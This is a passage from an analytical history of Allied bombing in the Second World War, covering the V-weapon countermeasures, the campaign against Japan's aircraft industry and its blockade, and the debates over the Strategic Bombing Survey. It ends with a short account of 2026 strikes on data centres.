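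The two-month total was more than three times what the Allies dropped on the Leuna oil plant in the whole war. The comparison overstates the loss to other campaigns, because a bomber needed less fuel to reach northern France than to reach Germany and so could carry more bombs. It was still a very large diversion, which was one of the things the Germans had wanted from the missiles.

The bombing had little visible effect on the launches. In the 32 days to 14 July, heavy bombers dropped about 40,400 tons on Crossbow targets, and 2,934 V-1s approached England. Over the next 32 days, the bombers dropped 28,700 tons, and 2,667 V-1s approached. The V-1s that approached England that summer carried about 6,300 tons of explosive, and the Allies dropped some 85,000 tons of bombs trying to stop them. Even if half the weight of each bomb was casing, the Allies used nearly seven times as much explosive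 as the V-1s carried.

The bomber commanders objected. Early target lists included the abandoned ski sites, and bombs aimed by radar through cloud missed by about 500 yards on average, far more than the width of the targets. In July a committee of British and American specialists advised stopping all but light attacks on the modified sites. Another planning committee found that no plan was guaranteed to do more than keep the rate of fire from rising. Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, overruled them. When he asked General Doolittle of the Eighth Air Force in August why his bombers were going to the Leipzig area instead of to Crossbow targets, Doolittle replied that there were no Crossbow targets near Leipzig.

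Tedder was under pressure from a government that was considering a mass evacuation of London and had to be seen trying to stop the missiles, even if it could not. General Morgan, who had led the early planning of the invasion, had predicted that the missiles would be more of a political problem than a military one.

The British also considered retaliating. They discussed using gas on the launch sites and announcing which German cities they would destroy. They rejected gas because its use would spread, and rejected the announcements because these would amount to negotiating with Germany. Eisenhower opposed any reprisals. The V-1 therefore did not provoke the Allies into a new kind of warfare, although they were already bombing German cities heavily.

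American tests on replica sites had favoured very low-level attacks by fighter-bombers. These would have used fewer resources than heavy bomber raids, and the official historians think they might have worked better. The Allies never tried them against the modified sites, perhaps mainly because opposition to them had already hardened during the earlier attacks on the ski sites.

### Depots, factories and the Mittelwerk

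General Spaatz wanted to hit the missiles before they reached the ramps. He proposed bombing the French storage depots, which were large enough for heavy bombers to hit, and the German factories that made gyrocompasses for the V-1. The Allies did some of this, but in July and August the Eighth Air Force attacked modified sites 116 times and depots only 15 times. From the records, even the depot raids seem to have had little effect on the rate of fire.

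Factories in Germany were more dangerous to attack. The RAF lost 35 bombers in 699 sorties, or 5 per cent, in two raids on Rüsselsheim, a centre of V-weapon production, compared with less than 1 per cent on its other Crossbow missions that summer. American bombers attacked Peenemünde three times in July and August. Walter Dornberger, who had run the German army's rocket programme, said after the war that the first of these raids delayed work more than the British raid of 1943 did.

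By then the Germans were assembling V-2s at the Mittelwerk, a factory in tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany. Aircraft makers had found underground plants slow and expensive to build, but the SS forced concentration-camp prisoners to do the work. It sent the first prisoners from Buchenwald within two weeks of the Peenemünde raid. They enlarged the tunnels and slept inside them, with little clean water or fresh air, and many died during the first winter. Prisoners later built the rockets under guards who hanged anyone suspected of sabotage. The camp, Dora, became the centre of a larger complex called Mittelbau. About 60,000 prisoners passed through it, and about 20,000 died.

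The Peenemünde raid gave the Germans another reason to move rocket production underground, where prisoners did the work and bombs could not easily reach it. The raid did not create the forced-labour system, which Germany was already using throughout its war industry.

### What ended the attacks

Allied soldiers ended the V-1 bombardment from France by capturing the launch areas. The last missile fired from there landed in Kent on 1 September 1944. Until then, shooting the missiles down was the best protection. Fandom's *Operation Crossbow*, a wiki page and so a weak source, reports that 4,261 of the 9,251 V-1s launched were destroyed, or 46 per cent.

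On 7 September Duncan Sandys, who had led the first British inquiry into the rockets, told the press that the battle of London was over except possibly for a few last shots. The first V-2 hit London the next evening. The Allies had prepared a plan to attack more than 250 targets when the rockets came, but they carried out almost none of it. They expected their armies to reach the launch areas soon, and the V-2 did less blast damage than the much cheaper V-1. But the launches continued until late March 1945. During those months fighters and fighter-bombers flew 10,270 sorties against the missiles, while heavy bombers flew only 991.

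Germany fired most of the later missiles at Antwerp, the port through which the Allies hoped to supply their armies. Between 8 September and late March, it fired 8,659 V-1s and 2,786 V-2s, only 1,951 of them at England. The earlier chapter of the official history gives a total of about 14,000 V-2s fired, which is inconsistent with these figures and probably a mistake.

V-1s killed about 6,000 people in Britain, and V-2s killed about 2,700. The missiles killed several thousand more in Belgium, mostly in and around Antwerp. On 16 December 1944, a single V-2 killed 567 people in an Antwerp cinema.

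### How much delay the bombing bought

The V-1 attack began five months after the planned date, and the V-2 attack nearly eight. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that bombing the launch sites had delayed the V-1 "appreciably" but that the attacks on Peenemünde "were not effective". It explained that V-1 production was already under way near Kassel and that V-2 production had moved underground.

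Bombing the V-1 sites probably delayed the attack by two months at most. Gruen reports that V-1s were available only in limited quantities by April 1944, so the loss of the ski sites can't explain the first three months of the delay. Some of the remaining delay came from Hitler, who held back missiles for a massed attack on London. The official historians think the bombing may still have delayed the attack until after the invasion. That would have mattered a good deal because southern England was full of troops and ships that spring, though the V-1 was too inaccurate to damage them reliably.

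The effect of the 1943 raid on Peenemünde is harder to judge. The Army Air Forces in World War II, the American official history, says the raid may have set the V-2 back by some months, while Gruen calls it a strategic failure and blames much of the rocket's lateness on technical faults. The Survey had some reason to belittle the raid, since it was a British night attack, and the official history had no obvious reason to flatter the RAF. A delay of a month or two is therefore plausible, and it would have had some value, since a V-2 ready in July could have flown from France alongside the V-1. But Hitler had already delayed the programme by at least two months in the spring of 1943, when he withdrew its priority after dreaming that the rocket would never reach England.

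### Launchers or factories

In principle, missile factories were better targets than most arms plants. The Enemy Objectives Unit had favoured attacking the production of weapons that are used up quickly, and a missile can be used only once. At 100 launches a day, a stock of 3,000 lasts a month. Stopping V-1 production completely would have stopped the attacks fairly soon. But the Allies did not know enough about where the Germans made the missiles, and the most important rocket plant was inside a hill.

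Destroying a launcher has an immediate effect, but it lasts only until the enemy builds another. Bombing the ski sites worked because they took months to build and were easy to see. But the Germans could build modified sites faster than the Allies destroyed them. As at Leuna in June 1944, there were too few attacks to keep up with the recovery, and the modified sites, unlike Leuna, could also be moved.

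Bombing factories also works only against retaliation that goes on for some time. Hitler once asked Dornberger whether he could fire 5,000 V-2s at England in one salvo, and Dornberger told him it was impossible. If Germany had had the rockets and launchers for that salvo, destroying its factories the day before would not have stopped it.

The wider bombing of German industry did not prevent the missile attacks either. It caused some shortages of parts, which Gruen counts among the reasons for delay. But by the summer of 1944 the Luftwaffe was shortest of trained pilots and aviation fuel, neither of which the missiles needed.

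## Japan's aircraft industry and the blockade

Japan had much less industry than Germany, and less spare capacity. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) puts Japan's economic potential at about a tenth of America's and says it had little unused plant capacity. Japan also had almost no oil and no bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and it relied on imports for good iron ore, coking coal and part of its food. An attacker could therefore stop Japanese aircraft production either by bombing the factories or by blockading imports, and the Americans did both.

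### Few engine plants, many small suppliers

Japanese factories raised aircraft output from 700 a month in the summer of 1942 to 2,572 in September 1944. A few large plants did most of the final work. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, part of a 1942 American air plan, estimated that at least 600 factories made aircraft, engines or parts, but that destroying those on a short list would eliminate about 78 per cent of both aircraft and engine production. According to Musashino City, the Nakajima company's Musashi plant near Tokyo made nearly 30 per cent of Japan's engines for fighters such as the Zero.

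The supply of parts was much more scattered. A network of outside suppliers, studied by the economic historian Okazaki, supported the rapid growth in aircraft output. In Tokyo, plants with fewer than 250 workers accounted for half of all industrial production. Bombers could aim at the big engine works but could not target thousands of workshops individually.

### The raids on the engine plants

The B-29, a new American long-range bomber, first attacked Japan from bases in China in June 1944. The main campaign began that November from the Mariana Islands, about 1,500 miles from Tokyo. Its first commander was Haywood Hansell, the former Eighth Air Force planner.

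On 24 November, 111 bombers set out for the Musashi plant. *How the Superfortress Paced the Attack Against Japan* (Boyle, 1964) reports that 88 dropped their bombs, but only 24 bombed the plant. Pacific Wrecks' *American missions against Musashino* says 35 bombed the plant, but also lists a second raid three days later in which 81 bombers took off and none hit the plant. The crews bombed from about 30,000 feet, often through cloud, and the Survey found that fewer than 10 per cent of their bombs landed in the target areas. By 9 March 1945 they had dropped 7,180 tons, almost all aimed at the aircraft industry and most of that at engine plants.

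Curtis LeMay, who had taken over the command, then turned to burning cities at night from about 7,000 feet. He also tried to hit single factories in the dark. *The All-Out B-29 Attack*, a chapter of the official air force history, describes a raid by 251 bombers on the Mitsubishi engine works at Nagoya on 24 March. They dropped 1,533 tons, of which 60 fell in the factory area. A week later, 121 bombers aimed 1,019 tons at Musashi, and four tons hit the target. LeMay's force lacked the marker bombs and bombsights for night attacks on single factories, and he gave up the attempt.

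The breakthrough came on 7 April, when bombers flying at about 20,000 feet in clear daylight destroyed 90 per cent of the Mitsubishi works with 611 tons of bombs. The same day another force hit Musashi with 2,000-pound bombs, because 500-pound bombs had done too little damage to its modern concrete and steel buildings. After one more raid on 12 April, Musashi made no more engines. It had taken eleven missions, four of which failed completely because of the weather. A February strike by navy carrier aircraft had done more damage than any single B-29 raid.

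### Moving the machines

The inaccurate early raids still had a large effect, because they persuaded the Japanese that the engine plants would eventually be destroyed. Firms began to disperse in a hurry, before the tunnels, buildings, roads, rail spurs and power connections at the new sites were ready. They had not moved earlier because the armed forces wanted every aircraft they could get. Unlike German firms, Japanese firms had little spare capacity to keep up output during the move.

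The Mitsubishi works at Nagoya is the clearest case. Four daylight raids did only minor damage there, and a night raid on 24 March caused no appreciable loss of production. Output had still slowed to 129 engines in March because the firm was moving out. After a later, very accurate raid, the plant made 15 engines in April and 44 in the rest of the war. At the March rate, it would have made roughly 500 more by the surrender, so even this raid deprived Japan of at most a few months of much reduced output.

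One naval aircraft depot had a similar experience even earlier. According to the Survey's *Army and Navy Depot Report*, a raid on 25 October 1944 set off a dispersal that, together with a switch to newer types of aircraft, crippled the depot's production. The bombers in the Marianas had not yet begun attacking Japan, so this raid came from China. The Survey's summary dismisses the raids from China as too light and inaccurate to produce significant results, but it may underrate the disruption they caused.

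The machines that manufacturers moved out in time survived. By June the B-29s were wrecking factories that had little left in them. They destroyed the empty buildings of the Kawasaki plant at Akashi on 22 June and bombed the plant again four days later. In July they demolished a propeller factory that had already moved out most of its machine tools.

### Ships, ore and oil

The attack on Japan's shipping began years before the raids from the Marianas. Japan entered the war with about 6 million tons of merchant ships and acquired another 4.1 million. By the surrender, 8.9 million tons of this had been sunk or put out of action, leaving about 12 per cent. Submarines caused 55 per cent of the losses, aircraft 31 per cent and mines 9 per cent. In the last months of the war, convoys and longer routes also cut the freight moved per surviving ship by 43 per cent.

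The Survey's figures show how this affected supplies:

| Input | Earlier level | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Imports began falling in August 1943 | None arrived after April 1945 |
| Bauxite | 136,000 tons imported in the second quarter of 1944 | 30,000 tons in the third quarter |
| Coal and iron ore | – | Imports down by two-thirds by mid-1944; ore cut off and coal almost so in March 1945 |
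| Food | 2,000 calories per person a day before the war | 1,900 in 1944 and 1,680 in the summer of 1945 |

Japan's bauxite stocks fell from seven months' supply at the end of 1941 to only 3,000 tons by the time imports collapsed in 1944. That was two days' supply at the rate bauxite had been arriving that spring. Aluminium already in the factories kept aircraft production going for longer.

The supply of steel for shipbuilding and aircraft also held up for a time, because the government diverted steel from tanks, trucks and civilian use. With good raw materials, steel mills could have made 13.6 million tons in 1944, but they made 5.9 million. In March 1945 Japan stopped importing iron ore so that its remaining ships could carry food and salt. By then the government had no steel left to divert from less important users. Overall war production had begun to fall by November 1944, and engine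 production had been declining since the middle of that year for lack of special steels. Bombers from the Marianas had barely begun their raids by November, so they can't have caused this downturn.

The B-29s did contribute to the last stage of the blockade. The US Navy had been asking since early 1944 for them to drop mines in Japanese waters. General Arnold's staff resisted, partly because one proposal would have used 405 of the 500 sorties they expected to fly in December. Another objection was that a blockade might take two years. Mining began on 27 March 1945, and the B-29s laid 12,034 mines in harbours and channels. After April, mines accounted for half of all the ships sunk or damaged. By then little Japanese shipping remained, and it was confined to short routes from Korea and Manchuria and along the coast.

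### Which loss came from which cause

By July 1945, Japan's industrial output was about 40 per cent of its 1944 peak. The Survey estimated how much physical capacity each industry had lost to bombs and dispersal together, and separately how far output had fallen. Putting the two side by side gives some idea of the causes:

| Industry | Capacity lost to bombs and dispersal | Fall in output by July 1945 | Main limit on output, according to the Survey |
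|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engines | 75% | 75% | Damaged plants and unfinished new ones; special steels also scarce |
| Airframes | 60% | 60% | Dispersal, made worse by bombing during the move |
| Shipbuilding | 15% | 75% | Steel |
| Aluminium | 35% (all light metals) | 91% | Bauxite |
| Oil refining | 83% | Over 85% (from 1943) | Crude oil |

For shipbuilding and aluminium, output fell much further than capacity, so the shortage of materials must have caused most of the loss. For engines and airframes, the output and capacity figures are the same, which suggests that factory capacity limited output that month. The figures match so exactly that the Survey's staff may have calculated one from the other.

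Neither the table nor the figures in the Survey's summary separate the effects of bombing from those of dispersal. The summary names dispersal as the primary cause of lost airframe production, but for engines it lists damage and delayed moves together without ranking them. The claim that dispersal reduced output more than the raids did is therefore well supported for airframes, and for Mitsubishi's engines up to March 1945, but not for engine production as a whole. If the firms had stayed where they were, the raid of 7 April would have caught all of Mitsubishi's machines in one place, so the losses from dispersal do not show that the firms should have stayed. Moving a year earlier would probably have disrupted production less, though it would have reduced the supply of aircraft when the forces badly wanted them.

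The effect of broken supply links is the hardest to measure. The best example is radar and radio equipment, where the fires in Tokyo destroyed the small factories that made the parts. The Survey also studied plants with more than 50 workers in 39 cities. In July 1945, bomb-damaged plants were producing 27 per cent of their peak output and undamaged plants 54 per cent. Some of the undamaged plants' suppliers had burned down, local transport had broken down, and workers were hungry or homeless. Across Japanese industry, the share of working hours lost rose from 20 per cent in 1944 to over 40 per cent. Hunger came mainly from the blockade and homelessness from the raids, so neither alone explains the lost hours. About 330,000 civilians died in the air attacks, including the two atomic bombings.

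### Factories with nothing to process

The Survey judged that even without any bombing of Japan's cities and industries, the loss of imports would have cut war production to between 50 and 60 per cent of its peak by August 1945. Actual industrial output in July was 40 per cent of its peak. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but together they imply that air attack removed a fifth to a third of what the blockade would have left.

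Much of the bombing was redundant because, in the Survey's words, the economy was "being destroyed twice over". Oil refining is the extreme case. From late June, a specially equipped force of B-29s with good radar dropped 9,084 tons on refineries and synthetic-fuel plants, with few losses. Raids on the industry cut Japan's refining capacity from 90,000 barrels a day to about 17,000, or 19 per cent. But *The All-Out B-29 Attack* reports that the refineries had been running at only 4 per cent of capacity before the campaign began, so Japan could still have refined more than four times as much oil as it had been refining. The chapter defends the raids as insurance, since the Americans did not know exactly how little oil was left. That is a fair defence of the decision, even though the raids turned out to be of little use.

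The aircraft plants are a less extreme case. Raids and dispersal were holding down production in July. If the factories had been spared, Japan would have built more aircraft, but only until its remaining aluminium ran out.

The strongest evidence against giving the blockade this much credit comes from unbombed cities. Hiroshima's output was still 83 per cent of its peak in July 1945, the month before the atomic bomb, and six cities on the northern island of Hokkaido were at 93 per cent in June. If lack of imports was enough to halve war production, production in these places should have fallen further. But they were not a fair sample. Hokkaido had some of Japan's main coal mines, and the Americans had first bombed the centres of the aircraft and metal industries, which depended most on imported materials. Plants in unbombed cities may also have received materials that wrecked factories could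 no longer use. Even so, the Survey's estimate looks somewhat high for the summer of 1945. The Survey's summary report gives no calculation for it, though the finding did at least run against the interest of the Survey's sponsors.

The Survey thought that the bombers should have extended the blockade inland by attacking the railways. Coal that could no longer travel by sea was moving on a few rail lines, through the tunnels from Kyushu and on the ferries from Hokkaido. The Survey estimated that 5,200 tons of bombs could have cut the rail system into isolated zones, and that one and a half times that tonnage each month would have kept it cut. The 5,200 tons is 5 per cent of what the B-29s dropped on cities. Carrier aircraft sank or damaged all twelve ferries in July, but the wider railway attack had barely begun when the war ended. The estimate may be optimistic, given how much bombing the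 German railways had withstood, although Japan had fewer alternative routes and was slower at repairs.

### The aircraft already built

Neither campaign removed the aircraft that Japan had already built. In October 1944 its pilots began crashing aircraft into American ships, in what became known as kamikaze attacks. By the end of the fighting on Okinawa they had flown 2,550 of these missions, and 475 had hit a ship or damaged one with a near miss. They sank about 45 vessels, mostly destroyers. The Americans diverted 2,000 B-29 sorties from Japan's cities and industries to bomb the airfields the kamikaze pilots flew from.

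The blockade had left the navy's last warships in port without fuel. It had also cut aviation fuel so severely that the Japanese reduced pilot training and even combat flights. But a suicide pilot needed little skill and no fuel to return. At the surrender Japan had more than 9,000 aircraft available for suicide attacks, three and a half times the number of suicide missions already flown, and had fitted out more than 5,000 of them. It was holding the aircraft for the American landings on Kyushu, planned for November 1945.

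## What the Survey concluded and what historians dispute

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Allied air power had been "decisive in the war in Western Europe", although Germany and Japan both still had weapons when they surrendered. Its judgment covered the bombing of industry as well as the defeat of the submarines, the protection of the Normandy landings and support for the armies.

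The Survey also drew narrower lessons, which it called signposts. Command of the air had to come first, because without it bombers could not attack an economy hard or often enough. Attacks did the most harm when they hit an industry or service that other industries depended on. Germany repaired its plants faster than the Allies had expected, and "no indispensable industry was permanently put out of commission by a single attack".

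The campaigns support most of this, though the lesson about basic industries is too broad. Steel is as basic as any product, but losing it was not decisive in the way that losing oil and transport was.

### The truck plant at Brandenburg

The Survey's rule about single attacks applies to whole industries, so the loss of one plant to one raid does not contradict it. On 6 August 1944 a single raid completely stopped the Opel works at Brandenburg, one of three plants that made most of Germany's trucks, and the works never recovered. That raid was only part of the damage to the truck industry. Raids in September and October shut down Daimler-Benz. Ford's plant at Cologne was not attacked, but it lost its component suppliers and much of its power. By December truck output was about 35 per cent of its average for the first half of the year.

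In Opel's case, "never" means the nine months that remained of the war. The rubber plant at Hüls had needed seven months to recover fully from one raid in 1943, when materials and transport were easier to get. Opel would have had to rebuild while the railways were failing and the oil plants had priority for repair crews. If the same damage had come a year earlier, Opel might well have recovered from it.

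Even a permanent loss of this kind took time to matter, because the army still had a large pool of trucks to draw on.

### Output that Germany never produced

German arms production roughly tripled under Speer, and much of the increase came while the Allies were bombing. That does not prove that the bombing failed, because a growing industry can lose a great deal of output and still grow. The right comparison is with what Germany would have produced without the raids. If C is that output and A is what Germany actually produced, the share lost is

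(C − A) / C

The records give A, but nobody can observe C. Every estimate of what bombing achieved therefore depends on how its author chose C.

Many estimates of the production lost to bombing are based on Germany's own production plans. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's aircraft report used such plans for its doubtful figure of 18,000 aircraft never built. Germany built about 53,000 aircraft in the same period, so that figure implies that it would have built about 71,000 without the bombing, and that it lost at most about a quarter of that output.

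In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), the historian Richard Overy cites a January 1945 calculation by Speer's ministry that, because of bombing, Germany had built 35 per cent fewer tanks than planned in 1944, 31 per cent fewer aircraft and 42 per cent fewer trucks. Overy argues that bombing limited production that would otherwise have kept rising. That is plausible, but the ministry had an interest in blaming the bombing for shortfalls it had caused itself.

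Estimates of the effect of the British raids on the Ruhr in 1943 depend heavily on the choice of C. The Survey found the raids cut steel production there by about 10 per cent. The Ruhr had 69 per cent of Germany's original capacity of 23 million tons a year, so the loss was at most about 130,000 tons a month. The historian Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), describes a shortfall of 400,000 tons a month. His figure is for total steel production, and he measures it against an increase German planners had already counted on.

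According to HistoryNet, Tooze argues that the missing steel caused component shortages throughout German industry, and that Bomber Command had "stopped Speer's economic miracle in its tracks". He notes that arms output made no sustained progress between July 1943 and February 1944. He also criticises the British for moving on to Hamburg and Berlin instead of continuing to attack the Ruhr.

The Survey based its low opinion of the city raids before the autumn of 1944 largely on ten bombed cities, where output usually recovered within a few weeks, partly because most factories stood on the outskirts. But a study of bombed cities would miss lost output at factories elsewhere that were waiting for parts from the Ruhr. The steel firms' own records show that in 1943 they lost more production to air-raid alerts than to damage, a loss that was also easy to overlook. Tooze has probably shown that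 the raids of 1943 did more than the Survey allowed. A halt in growth can have several causes, though, and the timing alone does not show how much of it bombing caused.

### Whether Germany was under-mobilised

The Survey argued that Germany could raise output under attack because it had mobilised late. On this view, Hitler had expected short wars, so Germany did not try to mobilise fully until its defeat at Moscow in the winter of 1941–42. In 1940 and 1941 it generally produced fewer arms than Britain, and in September 1941 Hitler was so sure of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production. Speer then tripled output, according to the Survey, mainly by using existing capacity.

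Tooze rejects this account, including the idea of a "lost economic opportunity" early in the war. He argues that Germany mobilised hard from the start, and that shortages of labour and raw materials held down weapons output while the government paid for new factories that would produce later. The Survey's point that few women entered industry is also weaker than it looks, because a large share of German women were already working in 1939, many on family farms.

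In *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, Scherner and Streb (2016) revise the figures for output and labour productivity and find no break in the trend in 1942, when Speer took office. They conclude that he and his statisticians created the apparent miracle by manipulating the numbers. If output was already growing steadily before he arrived, the sudden rise that the Survey took as evidence of earlier slack did not happen.

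Figures for civilian consumption partly support each side. The economic historian Avraham Barkai's index of real consumption per head, with 1936 as 100, fell from 108 in 1939 to 100 in 1942. Civilians were consuming less than at the start of the war, but still as much as in 1936.

The disagreement matters less for judging the bombing than it seems, because Tooze and the Survey may both be right. Germany may have been unable to build many more weapons in 1941, as Tooze argues, and still able to replace much of what the bombs destroyed, as the Survey concluded. An economy can be short of workers and steel and still have idle machines, as the aircraft plants did when they ran a single shift. Bombs mostly destroy buildings and machines, so of Germany's spare resources, the idle machines helped most after a raid.

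### Weapons lost before they reached the front

In *How the War Was Won* (2015), Phillips O'Brien asks how much of what Germany and Japan could have produced ever got into battle. He counts the weapons lost in combat, and also those that factories could not build because supplies had failed and those lost on the way to the front. *World War II*, the economist Harrison's (2015) review of the book, quotes O'Brien's conclusion that by 1944 only a minority of the two countries' war-making potential reached the battlefield.

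*How the War Was Won*, Alexander's review of the same book in a Royal Air Force journal, gives some of the evidence. Between November 1942 and June 1944 the Japanese navy lost 5,889 aircraft outside combat and 2,754 in combat. In 1944 the Luftwaffe lost an average of 73 per cent of its fighter strength every month, about half of it outside combat. By contrast, the armoured vehicles Germany lost at Kursk, the largest tank battle of the war, amounted to less than 1 per cent of its weapons production for 1943.

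O'Brien concludes that the air and sea war was decisive and the land battles on the eastern front were incidental. The major powers' spending fits his emphasis on aircraft and ships, except in the Soviet Union. Harrison calculates that around 1943–44 air and naval equipment made up 83 per cent of Japan's munitions output, 74 per cent of America's, about 65 per cent of both Germany's and Britain's, and 33 per cent of the Soviet Union's.

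But Harrison thinks O'Brien goes too far. A comparison of equipment leaves out the 800,000 men Germany lost at Stalingrad, and the Allies could not disarm Germany until infantry occupied it. Heavy spending on aircraft also doesn't show that aircraft decided the war. Planes, ships and infantry can partly replace one another, so a sensible government spends on each until a little more money would add the same fighting power anywhere, and at that point no single arm or front is decisive.

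Allied bombing also cannot explain all the German and Japanese aircraft losses outside combat. By Harrison's account, the Soviet Union lost half of its wartime combat aircraft in accidents, although German bombers did little lasting harm to its industry. Allied bombing contributed to accidents most clearly by reducing the fuel available for pilot training. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe* (2011), new German pilots went into combat with perhaps 110 hours of flying, compared with 360 for Americans.

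### Guns and workers kept at home

Germany also had to pay for air defence and repairs. The same article, by the retired American airman Phillip Meilinger, gives these figures:

| Resource | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft guns in 1943 | over 55,000 |
| Share of ammunition output that they used | 20% |
| Workers making anti-aircraft guns | 1 million |
| Workers on clearance, repair and dispersal | 2.5 million |
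| Workers replacing destroyed civilian goods | 1 million |

Air & Space Forces Magazine estimates that by D-Day, defence against air attack took a third of the German war economy. Alexander says that from mid-1943 Germany devoted 60 per cent of its weapons production to aircraft and anti-aircraft munitions and stripped the battlefronts of fighters. The bombing cannot have diverted all of that production, since Germany would have built many aircraft for its armies anyway. The one-third estimate is better, though it comes from a defender of the bombing.

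Meilinger asks what might have happened if the workers had been in uniform in Normandy. Many could not have fought there, because Germany relied heavily on foreign workers and prisoners whom it would not have armed. The guns and ammunition are a stronger example, because armies at the front needed both.

The Allies committed heavy resources to impose these burdens. The Survey estimated that air forces took 40 to 50 per cent of British war production, 35 per cent of American and 40 per cent of German. But even an equal loss of resources on both sides would have favoured the Allies because, by Harrison's estimate, the American economy in 1944 was as large as the British, Soviet, German and Japanese economies combined.

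### Doubts about the Survey

John Kenneth Galbraith, a director of the Survey, became one of the best-known sceptics about bombing. In a short recollection, online as American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024), he wrote that the great raids on Hamburg had eased the city's labour shortage by destroying banks, shops and restaurants, whose workers could then go to the shipyards. He also cited the recoveries in ball bearings and aircraft. These examples are fair, but he left out oil and railways, the Survey's best evidence of success.

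Galbraith said that the air force regarded the findings as "deeply inimical to its mission" and ignored them. Gentile (2000), in *Investigating Oneself*, argues instead that the airmen largely got the survey they wanted. In the autumn of 1943 General Arnold had asked a committee of eminent historians whether bombing could defeat Germany by early 1944. The committee said no, and suggested that civilian morale was a better target than industry. The airmen disliked both answers and later staffed the Survey with industrialists, economists and technical experts.

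According to Gentile, the airmen also shaped the Survey's questions. Its morale division, for example, was mainly interested in whether unhappy people worked less. Gentile concludes that an impartial report "was never really a possibility". D'Olier, the chairman, later boasted that the Survey's reports had helped the case for reorganising the armed forces, which gave the air force its independence in 1947.

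Galbraith and Gentile may both be right, because the airmen could quote the word "decisive" and ignore the chapter on ball bearings. Gentile's evidence is a good reason to distrust the Survey's emphasis and broad verdicts. But it does not show that the staff falsified plant records, and they did publish the failures.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the RAF's own survey largely agreed with the Americans that raids on city areas had done little to reduce production. This finding carries some weight because it went against the RAF's institutional interest. But the British survey wasn't neutral about targets either, since Solly Zuckerman, who had drawn up the plan to bomb railways, played a leading part in it.

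### Whether bombing made anyone surrender

Both surveys were mainly about production. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape asks whether bombing can force a government to give in. He distinguishes punishment, which hurts civilians, from denial, which wrecks the enemy's military plans. He argues that punishment rarely wins important concessions.

Germany fits his argument well. The Survey found that Germans under bombing lost faith in victory and in their leaders but mostly kept working. In 1944 the authorities arrested one German in every thousand for a political offence, but the discontent never threatened the regime. Alexander cites a similar point from Overy, that Germany was finally defeated only when the Soviets captured Berlin and Hitler died.

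Japan is a harder case because it surrendered before any invasion of its home islands. The Survey claimed that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or a planned invasion. Gentile reads this as crediting conventional bombing. Pape credits the blockade and the Soviet attack, which ruined Japan's plan for defending its home islands. Nobody can test the Survey's prediction, but Japan was saving thousands of aircraft for suicide attacks, which suggests that its commanders, at least, intended to go on fighting.

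### The human cost

The Survey counted 79,265 Americans and 79,281 British "lost in air action" in the European war, about 160,000 airmen in total. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes them all as deaths, which is probably a mistake, because the Army Air Forces recorded only about 52,000 battle deaths in all theatres. The American figure must also include captured men, and perhaps the wounded.

German statistics counted 250,253 people killed in air raids between January 1943 and January 1945, including foreign workers and soldiers in the cities. The Survey thought this too low. Its own minimum for the whole war was 305,000 killed, most of them civilians, and 780,000 wounded. Bombing also made about 7.5 million people homeless. British raids on cities caused much of this suffering, but American bombing was so inaccurate that American raids on factories and railways must have killed many civilians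 too.

### Strategic attack since 1945

Meilinger believes that the campaign against Germany was "most certainly" worthwhile. He points out that 86 per cent of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany fell after D-Day, and he attributes the disappointments of 1943 to a force that was still too small. He also thinks that planners missed some excellent targets, such as tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that high-performance aircraft engines needed and only a handful of plants made. But the Allies did not learn how important it was until after the war, so the example is weak support for a strategy that depends on identifying targets in time. Alexander, another advocate, sees O'Brien's book as a timely reminder of economic warfare now that Western forces are again preparing to fight major powers.

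Galbraith blamed the neglect of the Survey's findings for the bombing of North Korea and Vietnam, which he thought achieved as little as the bombing the Survey had studied, or less. Gentile argues that American airmen applied lessons from the war against Germany in Vietnam, a country with hardly any industry to destroy, and misread what was basically a civil war.

In 1991 Colonel John Warden, who had conceived the American air campaign against Iraq, believed bombing alone could virtually drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The coalition bombed for more than a month, then sent in ground forces that finished the war in four days. The bombing clearly made their job easier. But more than half of the coalition's air strikes were against Iraqi ground forces, so the quick victory is poor evidence that attacking an economy works.

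## Attacks on data centres in 2026

In 2026 data centres became targets in two wars, and in each war both sides attacked them. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf, and the United States and Israel struck at least two data centres in Tehran. That autumn Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres. Nobody has yet examined the records of these strikes as the Survey examined those of wartime bombing after 1945. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that own the buildings, which want to keep their customers, and from governments at war.

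Most of these sites provided ordinary cloud services, storing data and running software for other organisations. The strikes are therefore better evidence of how data centres break and recover than of the military value of AI compute.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February. Iran answered with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases. By 3 March the Gulf states had faced more than 1,000 drones, according to Rabechault's *Gulf defences unprepared for Iranian drones, analysts say* (2026). A few of these damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near a site in Bahrain, according to the company's account, quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS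 facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The company said the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that in some places water used to fight fires caused further damage.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. If one zone has a fire or a power cut, another is supposed to take over. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, so customers who had planned for the loss of one zone still lost service. The outages disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software.

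Amazon's estimates of the repair time lengthened over the weeks. The first two estimates in the table come from notices reproduced in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), and the third comes from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

| Date | What Amazon told customers |
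|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours to reconnect the first Emirati zone |
| 2 March | At least a day to restore power and connections in Bahrain |
| 30 April | Several months to restore operations in the Emirates |
| 15 September | Some data lost for good; next news on Bahrain in early 2027 |

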